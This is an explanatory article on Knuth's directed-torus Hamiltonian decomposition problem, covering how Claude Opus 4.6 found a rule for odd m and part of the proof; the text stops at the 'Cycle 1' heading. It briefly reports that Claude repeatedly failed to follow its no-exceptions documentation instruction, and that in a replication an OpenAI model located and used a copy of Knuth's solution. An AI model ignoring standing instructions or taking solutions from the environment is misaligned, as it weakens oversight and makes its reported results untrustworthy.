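# Claude Opus 4.6 and Donald Knuth's Hamiltonian cycle decomposition problem

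## The problem and what was known before February 2026

Donald Knuth's Hamiltonian cycle decomposition problem is a question in graph theory, the study of networks of points and links. It concerns a three-dimensional grid of one-way links that wraps around at its edges. The task is to divide the links into three closed routes, each of which passes through every point exactly once. Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, came across the problem while writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, his reference work on algorithms, and by late February 2026 he had worked on it for several weeks. His friend Filip Stappers then ran a session in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, found a rule that solves the problem for every grid of odd side length. Knuth proved the rule correct and described the discovery in a note, *Claude's Cycles*, which he dated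 28 February 2026 and revised in March.

### The graph and the task

A directed graph consists of points, called vertices, and one-way links between them, called arcs. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the arcs that visits every vertex exactly once and ends where it began.

In Knuth's graph, each vertex is a triple of whole numbers, written ijk. Each coordinate runs from 0 to m−1, where m is the side length, so the graph has m³ vertices. Arithmetic on the coordinates is modulo m, so adding 1 to m−1 gives 0. Knuth calls adding 1 in this way a "bump". Three one-way arcs leave every vertex, one for bumping each coordinate. With m = 3, the arcs from vertex 120 lead to 220 (bump i), 100 (bump j, which wraps from 2 to 0) and 121 (bump k). Mathematicians call a grid that wraps around like this a torus, and a common name for the graph is the directed torus D₃(m), where the subscript is the number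 of coordinates.

Knuth describes a digraph (directed graph) "with m³ vertices ijk" and lists the three arcs from each vertex. He then asks readers to try to "find a general decomposition of the arcs into three directed m³-cycles" for all m greater than 2.

A decomposition divides all the arcs into Hamiltonian cycles, with each arc in exactly one cycle. There must be three cycles, because every vertex has three outgoing arcs and a Hamiltonian cycle uses exactly one of them. At m = 3, the graph has 81 arcs, and a solution consists of three cycles of 27 arcs each. The problem is difficult because Knuth wanted a "general" solution, a recipe that works for every m. A solution for a single value of m is a finite list, which a computer can search for.

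A candidate decomposition can be described by a direction rule, which numbers the cycles 0, 1 and 2 and specifies which coordinate each cycle bumps at each vertex. There are six ways to assign the three coordinates to the three cycles at a vertex, so at m = 3, with 27 vertices, there are 6²⁷ direction rules, or about 10²¹. A computer testing a billion of them every second would need more than 30,000 years. At m = 4 there are about 6 × 10⁴⁹. A good search program can still handle small cases because it discards most candidates early, but searching case by case cannot cover infinitely many values of m.

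Every direction rule uses each arc exactly once, since the three cycles always leave a vertex by different arcs. A rule can still fail in two ways. Two arcs of the same cycle may lead into one vertex, which leaves some other vertex with no arc of that cycle leading into it. Or the arcs of one cycle may form several short loops instead of one long one.

### Why the obvious rule fails

The simplest direction rule has cycle 0 bump i at every vertex, cycle 1 bump j and cycle 2 bump k. No route merges with itself under this rule, but every route closes too early. At m = 3, the route on cycle 0 from 000 goes to 100, then 200, then back to 000, with j and k unchanged. The route from 001 is a different loop, through 101 and 201. There are nine combinations of j and k, so the arcs of cycle 0 form nine loops of length 3 instead of the required single loop of length 27. The same happens with cycles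 1 and 2.

The mathematician SangHyun Park of Yonsei University starts from this rule in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (2026). Park notes that, for general m, the rule gives m² separate loops of length m in each of the three directions. Each cycle in a solution must therefore bump different coordinates at different vertices, and these changes of direction must join all the short loops into one.

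### Layers and return maps

Long routes are much easier to follow when the vertices are grouped into layers by the value of s = (i+j+k) mod m, where i, j and k are a vertex's coordinates. There are m layers, each with m² vertices. Every arc increases exactly one coordinate by 1 modulo m, so it also increases s by 1 modulo m. Every route therefore passes through the layers in the same order, from layer 0 to layer 1 and so on up to layer m−1, returning to layer 0 after m steps.

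It is therefore enough to track where a route passes through layer 0. The return map sends each vertex of layer 0 to the vertex where the route next reaches that layer, m steps later. If no route merges with itself, the loops of the return map correspond one to one with the loops of the full route, and each full loop is m times as long. Park concludes that a cycle is Hamiltonian exactly when its return map runs through all m² vertices of layer 0 in a single loop. For m = 3, this means checking nine vertices instead of 27.

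Under the obvious rule, m bumps bring i back to its starting value, so the return map of cycle 0 leaves every vertex of layer 0 where it is. Each of those m² vertices is a loop of length 1 under the return map, which again gives m² full loops of length m.

A working rule is easier to see with two coordinates. The graph D₂(m) has vertices xy and two arcs from each vertex, one that bumps x and one that bumps y. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (Park, September 2026) decomposes it as follows. Let s = (x+y) mod m. Cycle 0 bumps x when s = 0 and y otherwise, and cycle 1 bumps y when s = 0 and x otherwise. Each cycle bumps the same coordinate at all vertices with the same s, so no two of those vertices step to the same vertex.

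Cycle 0 returns to layer 0 every m steps. In those steps it bumps x once and y m−1 times, so each return raises x by 1 modulo m. Cycle 1 bumps y once and x m−1 times, which lowers x by 1 modulo m. Layer 0 has m vertices, one for each value of x, and repeatedly adding or subtracting 1 runs through all m values before any repeats. Both return maps are therefore single loops, so both cycles are Hamiltonian for every m ≥ 2.

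At m = 3 the vertices of layer 0 are 00, 12 and 21. Cycle 0 is

00 → 10 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 02 → 00

and cycle 1 is

00 → 01 → 11 → 21 → 22 → 02 → 12 → 10 → 20 → 00.

Each cycle passes through all nine vertices, and together the two use all 18 arcs. Every third vertex on a cycle lies in layer 0. Cycle 0 visits that layer at 00, 12 and 21, so x goes 0, 1, 2. Cycle 1 visits it at 00, 21 and 12, so x goes 0, 2, 1.

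A shift reaches every value of x exactly when it shares no factor greater than 1 with m, which makes it a unit modulo m. Suppose m = 4 and cycle 0 bumps x in two of the four layers and y in the other two. Each return then raises x by 2, so a route that starts at x = 0 meets layer 0 only at x = 0 and x = 2, and the cycle splits into two loops of eight vertices. The two-coordinate rule never fails because its shifts are 1 and −1, which are units for every m.

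This method fails with three coordinates. If a direction rule for D₃(m) depends only on s, as the two-coordinate rule does, every return to layer 0 shifts i, j and k by the same fixed amounts. After m returns, each coordinate has moved by a multiple of m, so the route is back where it started and has visited at most m of the m² vertices in layer 0. For m = 3, it closes after at most nine steps and misses at least 18 vertices. A successful rule must therefore depend on the individual coordinates as well as on s, which makes it possible for routes to merge again. For example, vertices 100 and 010 are both in layer 1, and if a cycle bumps j at the first and i at the second, both arcs end at 110.

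### Where the problem came from

Knuth posts drafts of *The Art of Computer Programming* online long before they become books. The torus problem is in one of them, *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles* (2025), which previews Section 7.2.2.4. His web page *Recent News* lists this draft among the preliminary sketches for later parts of Volume 4C.

Knuth's draft describes ancient icosahedra whose faces are marked with Greek letters, so that following the alphabet leads from each face to a neighbouring one. It also covers the knight's tours of the ninth century, in which a chess knight visits every square of the board, and William Rowan Hamilton, who devised a game based on routes around the dodecahedron and after whom the subject is named. Much of the rest consists of algorithms and a long set of exercises. In the preface to the version of 4 December 2025, Knuth warns that the text is immature and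 asks experts for help. Exercises rated 46 or higher for difficulty are research problems, and he says that the answers to other exercises contain further unsolved questions.

The torus problem was a question of this second kind. Knuth had solved the case m = 3 and asked for a generalization in the answer to an exercise. The December draft also has a similar but finite exercise, which is to find three Hamiltonian cycles that together contain every edge of the Grabarchuk graph. This graph has 64 vertices in a 4 × 4 × 4 arrangement, and its links run both ways. One set of three cycles solves that exercise, but it would solve the torus problem for only one value of m.

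Stappers had already contributed to the draft. Knuth thanks him in the preface for detailed comments, credits him with an exercise about chess pieces that capture one another in a circuit, and names him and Nikolai Beluhov as the source of an infinite family of knight's tours that wind around the centre of the board. Stappers also worked on the torus question and found decompositions empirically for every m from 4 to 16. The largest of these graphs has 4,096 vertices and 12,288 arcs.

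Knuth concluded from these results that decompositions very probably exist for every m greater than 2. The thirteen cases were good evidence because they include odd and even numbers, primes, powers of primes and products of different primes, so an obstruction that depended on divisibility by a small number would probably have appeared among them. But the solutions lacked a common pattern. A decomposition found by search at m = 15 need not resemble the one at m = 16, and neither shows how to construct one for m = 17.

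### What earlier theorems covered

Knuth requires m to be greater than 2 because Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved the case m = 2 impossible in a 1982 paper, which he cites. With m = 2 the graph is a cube. Bumping a coordinate twice restores it, so each of the cube's twelve edges has two arcs, one in each direction. Park counts twelve directed Hamiltonian cycles in this graph and finds that at least two of any three share an arc.

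The impossibility follows from counting how often each cycle bumps each coordinate. To return to its start, a route must bump each coordinate an even number of times. A Hamiltonian cycle on the cube has eight steps and must change all three coordinates, so it bumps one coordinate four times and the other two twice each. The graph has eight arcs for each coordinate, and the three cycles can use all eight only if one cycle uses four and the others use two each. Therefore one cycle must bump i four times, another j, and the third k.

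- The cycle with four i-bumps crosses all four edges of the cube that run in the i direction.
- The cycle with four j-bumps crosses two edges in the i direction. It bumps j at every second step, so j changes twice between the two crossings, and both edges have the same value of j.
- The cycle with four k-bumps crosses two edges in the i direction that have the same value of k, for the same reason.

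Exactly one edge in the i direction has those values of j and k, whatever they are. All three cycles must use that edge, but it has only two arcs.

Most of the other earlier work concerns a wider family of graphs, whose sides may have different lengths. The Cartesian product of two directed cycles, of lengths m and n, is a grid with vertices xy in which x wraps around at m and y at n. Trotter and Erdős determined when such a grid has a Hamiltonian cycle, and Keating determined when it has two that share no arc and so form a decomposition. Darijani, Miraftab and Morris state both criteria in *Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles* (2022). Let g be the greatest common divisor of m and n. The sum x + y is defined only modulo g, so the grid has g layers. A Hamiltonian cycle must bump the same coordinate throughout any one layer. Suppose it bumps x in a of the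 layers and y in the other b, where a + b = g and both numbers are at least 1. Trotter and Erdős showed that a Hamiltonian cycle exists exactly when a and b can be chosen so that a shares no factor greater than 1 with m, and b shares none with n. In a decomposition, the second cycle makes the opposite choice in every layer, so Keating's criterion requires that neither a nor b share such a factor with m or with n.

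Park gives two small examples of grids with no decomposition. The 3 × 4 grid has only one layer, but a and b each need at least one, so it has no Hamiltonian cycle. The 3 × 6 grid has three layers, and a = 2, b = 1 gives a Hamiltonian cycle. The leftover arcs have a = 1, b = 2, and since 2 divides 6, they form two loops of nine vertices instead of one loop of 18. When both sides have length m, a = 1 and b = m−1 always satisfy both criteria, and this choice is the two-coordinate rule described above. The two theorems settle every question of this type for two coordinates, but they do not extend to three.

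The main result for three or more coordinates was Curran and Witte's theorem that the product of three or more directed cycles, each of length at least 2, always has a Hamiltonian cycle. Knuth's graph therefore has at least one Hamiltonian cycle for every m. Removing that cycle's arcs leaves two outgoing arcs at each vertex. The theorem doesn't establish whether the remaining arcs form two more Hamiltonian cycles, and for m = 2 they never do.

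Two other groups of results cover related problems but don't solve this one. The first solves the undirected version, in which links can be followed both ways. Kotzig showed in 1973 that the product of two undirected cycles splits into two Hamiltonian cycles, and Darijani and colleagues credit Aubert and Schneider with the extension to any number of cycles of length at least 3. Erasing the arrows from a directed solution gives an undirected one, but adding arrows to an undirected solution usually fails, because an undirected Hamiltonian cycle can raise i in one place and lower it in another. The second group concerns dense directed graphs. As Park explains, a theorem of Kühn and Osthus covers large graphs in which the number of arcs at each vertex grows in proportion to the number of vertices, if the graphs also meet a condition on how well they expand. The theorem doesn't apply to Knuth's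 graph, which has three outgoing arcs at each vertex however large m becomes.

The closest work before 2026 was about paths. A Hamiltonian path visits every vertex once but does not have to return to its start. In 1985 J. A. Gallian asked whether the product of two directed cycles always has two Hamiltonian paths that share no arc. Darijani and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2025, proved that it does, and that the same holds for products of four or more directed cycles. With three cycles they could prove it in most cases:

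- when some two of the three cycles have a product with a Hamiltonian cycle;
- when the three lengths are not all even or all odd;
- when at least one of the lengths is 2.

They also left open whether the number of Hamiltonian paths that share no arcs grows without bound as the number of cycles in the product increases.

Knuth's graph falls under the first of the three-cycle cases, because the product of two directed cycles of equal length always has a Hamiltonian cycle. D₃(m) therefore has two arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths for every m. This is much weaker than a decomposition, because the paths need not close up and about a third of the arcs belong to neither. In the cube (m = 2), for example, the two paths exist but the three cycles do not. Knuth had missed the paper until Keston Aquino-Michaels, who was also working on the torus problem, drew attention to it in March 2026, and he remarked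 that it does not solve the decomposition problem. In May, Park (2026) proved the remaining three-cycle cases in *Two Arc-Disjoint Hamiltonian Paths in Finite Two-Generated Abelian Cayley Digraphs*, again only for two paths.

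## The one-hour session: how Claude was prompted and what it tried

Claude Opus 4.6 was about three weeks old when Stappers gave it Knuth's problem. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February 2026 (Shah, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6 debuts as Anthropic targets 'vibe working' shift*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists software engineering and agentic tasks among its strengths. In an agentic task, the model works in steps: it writes a program, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. It can also spend extra time reasoning before it answers. The public web pages in its training data ran to May 2025, nine months before anyone is known to have had a general solution to the problem. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page lists four later Opus models: 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5.

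Stappers does not appear to have published a log of the session or an account of his own, so Knuth's note is the source for what happened. Knuth numbers the attempts as Claude did, from 1 to 31, and quotes Claude's summaries of many of them. He skips about half of the attempts or mentions them only in general terms, and he does not name the tool Stappers used to run the model.

### The prompt

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words. Knuth doesn't mention Stappers giving any hint about the form of the answer. Stappers had already found decompositions for every m from 4 to 16, but nothing in Knuth's note suggests that he gave them to Claude.

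He did instruct Claude to write its experiments as numbered Python programs and keep a summary of its progress in a file called plan.md. After every run, without exception, Claude had to document the exploration in this file before doing anything else.

An order like this is useful because a language model works from a context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and a long session of programs and output fills that window. Anthropic engineers have said that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills. One of their remedies is to clear the window and start again with a written handoff that records the state of the work and the next steps. A progress file can serve as that handoff. It also gives the human in charge something to read, and it probably explains why Knuth could tell the story in such detail.

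### Formulas and a first search

Claude began by restating the problem as a search for a direction rule, which it called sigma. The rule numbers the coordinates i, j and k as 0, 1 and 2 and assigns each vertex an arrangement of these three digits. For example, 201 means that at that vertex cycle 0 bumps k, cycle 1 bumps i and cycle 2 bumps j. Claude then had to find a rule that makes each of the three cycles a single loop.

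Claude first looked for a simple formula. It restricted the rule to the three arrangements 012, 120 and 201, in which the digits keep their cyclic order. A single number g, equal to 0, 1 or 2, then determines which coordinate each cycle bumps at a vertex. Cycle 0 bumps coordinate g, cycle 1 the next coordinate and cycle 2 the one after that. This reduces the number of candidates at m = 3 from 6²⁷ to 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Claude tried linear formulas, g = (a·i + b·j + c·k) mod 3 with fixed coefficients a, b and c, and some quadratic ones, but none of them worked.

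When m = 3, a short argument rules out every linear formula. Bumping i, j or k adds a, b or c respectively to g, modulo 3. The coordinate a given cycle bumps at a vertex depends only on g, so the value of g at one vertex determines its value at the next. Since g has only three possible values, the bumps soon settle into a repeating pattern of at most three steps. Each repetition shifts the route by the same amounts, modulo 3, so three repetitions return it to where the pattern started. The route therefore visits at most nine of the 27 vertices, but a Hamiltonian cycle must visit all of them.

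In its second exploration, Claude tried a brute-force search at m = 3. Its program used depth-first search, filling in the rule one vertex at a time. When a partial rule breaks a requirement, for instance because a cycle has closed too early, the program goes back to the most recent choice and tries the next option. The speed of this method depends on pruning, which means detecting a hopeless partial rule early and skipping everything that would follow from it. Claude's program pruned too little to get through the 6²⁷ possibilities, and Claude recorded in its summary that the attempt was too slow.

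### Serpentine cycles

The third exploration dropped one coordinate and looked at the two-dimensional grid. Claude found a route that it called a serpentine and wrote as [0ᵐ⁻¹1]ᵐ. The digits name the coordinate to bump, and the raised letters give the number of repetitions: bump x m−1 times, bump y once, and do all of this m times. At m = 3 the route is

00 → 10 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 02 → 00.

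The serpentine passes through all nine vertices, and the remaining arcs form a second Hamiltonian cycle, so the two cycles are a complete decomposition in two dimensions. The serpentine bumps y when x + y leaves remainder m−1 when divided by m, and bumps x otherwise. Apart from the choice of layer, it is one of the two cycles in the two-coordinate rule described above.

Knuth found this step really impressive. Claude had identified the grid as a Cayley digraph, a graph in which each arc comes from adding one of a few fixed elements of a group, here (1,0) and (0,1). It had also written the cycle in a form that makes sense for every m, although it mentioned only m = 3 in its summary.

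Exploration 4 carried the idea into three dimensions. The pattern that Claude wrote down contains a slip. Read literally, it gives a route of only 15 steps at m = 3, where 27 are necessary. Knuth corrects it to [[0ᵐ⁻¹1]ᵐ⁻¹0ᵐ⁻¹2]ᵐ and recognises it as the modular m-ary Gray code, a classical sequence that appears on page 299 of Volume 4A of his own book. A Gray code lists all strings of a given length so that neighbouring strings differ in one digit, and in the modular version the digit that changes always goes up by 1 modulo m. Such a list is a route in Knuth's graph. At m = 3 it begins

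000 → 100 → 200 → 210 → 010 → 110 → 120 → 220 → 020 → 021,

which covers the nine vertices with k = 0 before moving on to k = 1. In terms of layers, the route bumps i everywhere except in layer m−1. There it bumps k if i = 0 and j otherwise.

This gave Claude one Hamiltonian cycle for every m. It removed the cycle's arcs and looked for two more cycles in what remained, where every vertex has two outgoing and two incoming arcs. Claude reported a "rigid structure making decomposition difficult". In exploration 5, it found some cycles in the remaining graph, but Knuth says they did not work out.

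In fact, no two cycles could have completed the decomposition. Take m = 3 and suppose that one of the two missing cycles bumps i at 002, which leads to 102. The only other remaining arc into 102 comes from 101, by bumping k. The cycle cannot enter 102 twice, so it must bump i at 101, which leads to 201. The only other remaining arc into 201 comes from 200, by bumping k, so the cycle must bump i at 200 as well. The same step repeats through all nine vertices of layer 2, so the cycle must bump i at every one. That leaves no i-bumps for the other missing cycle, because the serpentine uses all the i-bumps in layers 0 and 1. A cycle that never bumps i never changes i, so it misses two thirds of the graph. The same reasoning applies for every m, so no decomposition contains the three-dimensional serpentine.

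### Layers, search and simulated annealing

Several more attempts failed, including one that focused on the choices at vertices where i+j+k leaves remainder m−1 when divided by m. Claude's next useful idea came at exploration 15, and it called this idea a fiber decomposition. The fibers are the layers described above.

Within a layer, i and j are enough to identify a vertex, because k follows from s, i and j. For example, at m = 5 the vertex 314 lies in layer 3 at position (3,1). Every bump moves the route to the next layer. Bumping i also shifts the position by (1,0), bumping j shifts it by (0,1), and bumping k leaves it unchanged. Claude could now treat the task as choosing which of these three moves each cycle takes at each layer and position.

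Claude tried the simplest kind of rule, one that depends only on the layer, and found that it fails, as such rules always do with three coordinates. It also ran a random local search, which starts from a complete rule and repeatedly makes small changes to try to improve it. The search found valid decompositions for m = 3, but Claude saw no pattern in them that would carry over to other values of m.

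By exploration 18, Claude had turned the whole layer scheme into a program and was again searching exhaustively at m = 3. The search found a valid decomposition in 0.1 seconds, after examining 10,932 nodes, or partial rules. Exploration 2 had searched the same space of possible rules without success. Knuth does not explain the difference, but layers make early pruning easier. In a valid rule, each cycle must map the nine vertices of one layer to nine different vertices of the next, and a program can check this as soon as it has filled in a single layer.

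The decomposition from exploration 18 used the same arrangement at all nine vertices of layer 0. Claude called such a layer uniform, and in exploration 20 it found another uniform layer in a solution for m = 4. That solution came from simulated annealing, a search method Claude relied on heavily for the rest of the session.

Simulated annealing is a form of random local search that can escape from dead ends. The program starts with a complete but faulty candidate and scores how faulty it is. For this problem, the score might count the places where a cycle merges with itself and any loops beyond three. The program then makes a small random change, such as a new arrangement at one vertex. It always keeps a change that lowers the score, and keeps one that raises the score with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the size of the increase and T is a number called the temperature. At T = 2, an increase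 of 2 has a 37 percent chance of acceptance. At T = 0.5, the chance is below 2 percent. The program starts at a high temperature to explore widely, then gradually lowers it until it rarely accepts a change that raises the score. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling gives a metal a more orderly structure.

A search that accepted only improvements would often get stuck at a candidate with a few faults that no single change can repair. Annealing can escape by making the candidate temporarily worse. But it cannot show that no solution exists, and because its changes are random, the solutions it finds need not be tidy or resemble one another from one m to the next.

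In exploration 21 Claude returned to the two-dimensional serpentine, now as a rule for moving within the layers. The rule moves from (i,j) to (i,j+1) if i+j leaves remainder m−1 when divided by m, and to (i+1,j) otherwise. Combining a uniform choice in layer 0 with a version of the serpentine in all other layers looked promising, but only when m was odd. This is the first point in Knuth's account where odd and even m behave differently.

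The finding led Claude to run a series of larger annealing experiments. During exploration 24 it reported solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but saw no way to generalise them. By the end of exploration 25 it had concluded that annealing could produce solutions but not a general construction, and it wrote in its summary, "Need pure math." Claude was now roughly where Stappers had started, with decompositions for particular values of m but no general rule.

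### The near miss

Claude then set layers aside to "think directly about what makes a Hamiltonian cycle". In exploration 27 it took the three-dimensional serpentine as cycle 0 and rotated the coordinates to get the second cycle, so that j replaced i, k replaced j, and i replaced k. It rotated them again to get the third. Renaming coordinates does not change the shape of a route, so all three cycles had to be Hamiltonian. Claude checked this for every m from 3 to 9.

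The remaining question was whether the three cycles ever use the same arc. They do not outside layer m−1, because cycle 0 always bumps i there, cycle 1 always bumps j and cycle 2 always bumps k. Inside that layer they collide at 3(m−1) vertices, exactly those where at least one coordinate is 0. At m = 3, for example, cycles 0 and 1 both bump k at vertex 011 and cycle 2 bumps i, so no cycle bumps j.

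| m | Vertices with a conflict | All vertices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 27 |
| 5 | 12 | 125 |
| 7 | 18 | 343 |
| 9 | 24 | 729 |

No decomposition contains the serpentine, so any successful repair would have had to change cycle 0 and, by symmetry, each of the other two cycles. The construction therefore needed more than a small repair, even though the share of bad vertices falls from 22 percent at m = 3 to about 3 percent at m = 9.

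Claude could not resolve the conflicts, and in exploration 29 it asked whether they could be resolved at all. According to Knuth, it proved that many plausible scenarios were impossible. Claude wrote in its summary that this "kills" the whole approach of combining rotation with special treatment for a single layer, and that the direction function must be free to take different values across a rotation orbit (a set of vertices that turn into one another when the coordinates rotate, such as 012, 120 and 201). This meant the three cycles could not simply be rotated copies of one simple pattern. The result was useful because the near miss had made that kind of symmetry look like the natural place to keep searching.

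### The rule

In exploration 30, Claude returned to a solution that simulated annealing had found in exploration 20. Claude noticed that the arrangement in each layer depended on only one coordinate, which was j in layer 0 and i in layers 1 and 2. Knuth does not give the value of m, but a graph with only layers 0, 1 and 2 has m = 3, so exploration 20 presumably covered that case as well as m = 4.

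The observation made the solution much simpler to describe. A direction rule for m = 3 ordinarily needs a table of 27 entries, one for each vertex. If each layer needs only one coordinate, the table has just nine entries, three for each layer. A table that small can suggest conditions such as "j is at its maximum" or "i is 0", which still make sense for larger m.

In exploration 31 Claude turned the pattern into a Python program that builds the three cycles from a few conditions on s, i and j. It tested the program for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and every case was correct. Claude wrote in its summary, "All three cycles are Hamiltonian, all arcs are used, perfect decomposition!" By then the session had lasted about an hour, an average of two minutes per exploration.

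After exploration 25, Claude had concluded that more annealing would not produce a general construction and that it needed pure mathematics. It was right about annealing, and the annealed solutions for larger m did not help it find a construction either. But after its attempt at a more elegant, symmetrical construction failed, it found the rule by re-examining a small example it had had since exploration 20, not through pure mathematics.

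Stappers then ran the program for all 50 odd values of m from 3 to 101, the largest of which gives a graph with more than a million vertices. Every run produced a perfect decomposition. He concluded that the problem was solved for odd m and sent the news to Knuth, who says in the note of 28 February that he had learned of it the day before. Knuth supplied the proof himself, as neither Claude's five tests nor these 50 amounted to one.

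### What went wrong

The numbered list of explorations makes the session look smoother than it was. Stappers told Knuth that Claude sometimes stopped on random errors and he had to restart it, which lost some of the earlier search results. He also had to remind Claude after every two or three test programs to document its progress in plan.md, although the original instruction allowed no exceptions.

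In Knuth's account, Stappers posed the problem, set the rules for documentation, restarted the model, repeated the reminders and tested the final program. Knuth calls this "guidance/coaching". He reports no mathematical suggestion from Stappers during the hour that led to the odd rule, though nobody else can check this without a log. People have since disagreed about how much credit the human side deserves.

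After Claude succeeded with odd m, Stappers asked it to continue with even m. It got stuck after a while. By the end, Stappers told Knuth, Claude could no longer write or run its test programs properly, which Stappers found "very weird". He stopped the search and tried the even case again in early March.

Some readers on the forum Hacker News suspected that the context window had filled up. That would fit a known weakness, "context rot", in which performance declines as a conversation grows longer. Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Opus 4.6 that the new model is much less prone to this than earlier ones. The company also introduced a feature that automatically replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary, which prevents the window from overflowing but can lose details. Nobody has published evidence that would settle what happened, and the restarts make it unclear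 how long any one conversation had become.

A Hacker News user called lhl tried to repeat the experiment with stricter working rules. The first attempt was not a valid test because an OpenAI model got stuck, searched for help and found a copy of Knuth's paper on the same computer. lhl then ran new sessions without the paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex found other solutions for odd m from 5 upwards. Opus 4.6 tried more approaches but, in lhl's words, "did not find any proofs". All three models kept full logs, recorded their failed approaches and wrote programs to check their answers before they started searching, so the trouble with documentation was avoidable.

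These runs are weak evidence about how the models compare, because lhl describes a single clean session for each and claims no expertise in mathematics. They do suggest that Opus 4.6 would not have found a rule every time, even with better record-keeping than Stappers got from it. They also show that other models available at the time could solve the odd case.

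## The rule Claude found and why it works

The rule Claude wrote in exploration 31 fits in a six-line table. Knuth prints it as a short C program, simplified from Claude's Python program. At a vertex ijk, the rule depends only on the layer s = (i+j+k) mod m and one coordinate, which is j in layer 0 and i in every other layer.

| Layer | Condition | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
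| s = 0 | j = m−1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m−1 | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m−1 | i = m−1 | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m−1 | i ≠ m−1 | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m−1 | i ≠ 0 | j | k | i |

For example, at m = 5 the coordinates of vertex 412 add up to 7, which is 2 mod 5, so the vertex lies in layer 2, one of the middle layers (0 < s < m−1). Since i = 4 = m−1, the third line applies. Cycle 0 bumps k to reach 413, cycle 1 bumps i to reach 012, and cycle 2 bumps j to reach 422.

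Every line of the table contains i, j and k once each, so this is a direction rule and uses each arc exactly once. It remains to prove that each cycle is a single loop of m³ vertices, not several shorter ones.

Under the fourth line, cycle 0 bumps j, cycle 1 bumps i and cycle 2 bumps k. This is the obvious rule with the coordinates renamed, and on its own it would produce only loops of length m. The other five lines are exceptions that must join these loops together. The fourth line covers most vertices when m is large, including 97 percent of them at m = 101, but at m = 3 the exceptions cover 21 of the 27 vertices.

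### Cycle 0 at m = 3

When m = 3, the only middle layer is layer 1. The table below shows all of cycle 0. Each line lists three vertices in the order the cycle visits them, followed by the three bumps it makes. The last bump on each line leads to the first vertex of the next line, and the last line leads back to 000.

| Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | 011 | k, j, k |
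| 012 | 010 | 020 | k, j, k |
| 021 | 121 | 101 | i, j, j |
| 111 | 112 | 122 | k, j, j |
| 102 | 100 | 110 | k, j, j |
| 120 | 220 | 221 | i, k, j |
| 201 | 202 | 200 | k, k, j |
| 210 | 211 | 212 | k, k, j |
| 222 | 022 | 002 | i, j, k |

The route starts at 000. In layer 0, cycle 0 bumps k unless j = 2, so it goes to 001. In layer 1 it bumps j, because i is not 2, and reaches 011. In layer 2 it bumps k, because i is 0, and reaches 012, back in layer 0. The same three bumps then take it to 021. Here j = 2, so the route bumps i for the first time and moves to 121.

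When i = 1, the rule bumps j instead of k in layer 2. The route visits all nine vertices with i = 1 and leaves them from 120, where j is 2 again. When i = 2, the rule also bumps k instead of j in layer 1. The route visits all nine vertices with i = 2, leaves them from 222, and then visits the last two vertices with i = 0, which are 022 and 002. Each of the 27 vertices appears in the table once.

Cycle 0 bumps i in only three of these 27 steps. For general m, it bumps i only at the m vertices of layer 0 with j = m−1, one for each value of i. At m = 101, that is 101 times in more than a million steps. Cycles 1 and 2 use all the other arcs that bump i.

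### What the return maps have to show

The list for m = 3 can be checked by eye, but a proof for every odd m has to follow the route in general terms. The return map makes this manageable, because it records only the first column of the table. In layer 0 a pair (i,j) is enough to name a vertex. For cycle 0 at m = 3 the pairs are

(0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,1), (1,0), (1,2), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2).

A cycle is Hamiltonian when its return map runs through all m² pairs in a single loop, which also guarantees that the route never merges with itself. If two stretches of the route met between one visit to layer 0 and the next, they would follow the same arcs from there to the same vertex of layer 0, but in a single loop they arrive at different vertices.

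A separate check for merging routes is therefore unnecessary. Park proves this as a lemma and points out that it depends on all layers having the same size. *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* also uses return maps, but for another rule for odd m. Its own lemma assumes that routes do not merge. The note never checks this, but Park's lemma shows that no check is needed.

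Counting the bumps of i and j during one trip from layer 0 back to layer 0 gives each return map. A trip has one step in layer 0, m−2 steps in the middle layers and one step in layer m−1.

### Cycle 0

Start a trip at (i,j) with j ≠ m−1. In layer 0 the route bumps k, which changes neither i nor j. In the middle layers it bumps j each time, unless i = m−1, when it bumps k each time. In layer m−1 it bumps j, unless i = 0, when it bumps k. So i stays the same for the whole trip, and the change in j depends only on i:

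| Value of i | Bumps of j in the middle layers | Bumps of j in layer m−1 | Change in j, modulo m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m−2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 to m−2 | m−2 | 1 | −1 |
| m−1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

If the trip starts at j = m−1, the route bumps i in layer 0. It makes the rest of the trip with the new value of i, and j changes by the amount the table lists for that value.

The route enters the pairs with a given i from a pair with j = m−1, so its first j there is m−1 plus the change for this i. Each later step adds the same change until j equals m−1, and then the route moves to the next i. If the change is a unit modulo m, repeatedly adding it to m−1 produces all m residues, with m−1 last. The route therefore visits all m pairs with this i before it leaves.

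The changes −1 and +1 are units mod m for every m. The change −2, which applies when i = 0, is a unit only if m is odd. So for odd m, the route covers all the pairs with i = 0, then all those with i = 1, and so on up to i = m−1. It then enters i = 0 at the same pair as before. This makes a single loop of m² pairs, so cycle 0 is Hamiltonian.

At m = 5 the order is as follows.

| Value of i | Values of j, in order |
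|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0, 3, 1, 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The route works like an odometer. One wheel, j, turns all the way round before the other, i, moves forward one place. Unusually, the j wheel's speed, and sometimes its direction, depends on the i wheel's position.

### Cycle 1

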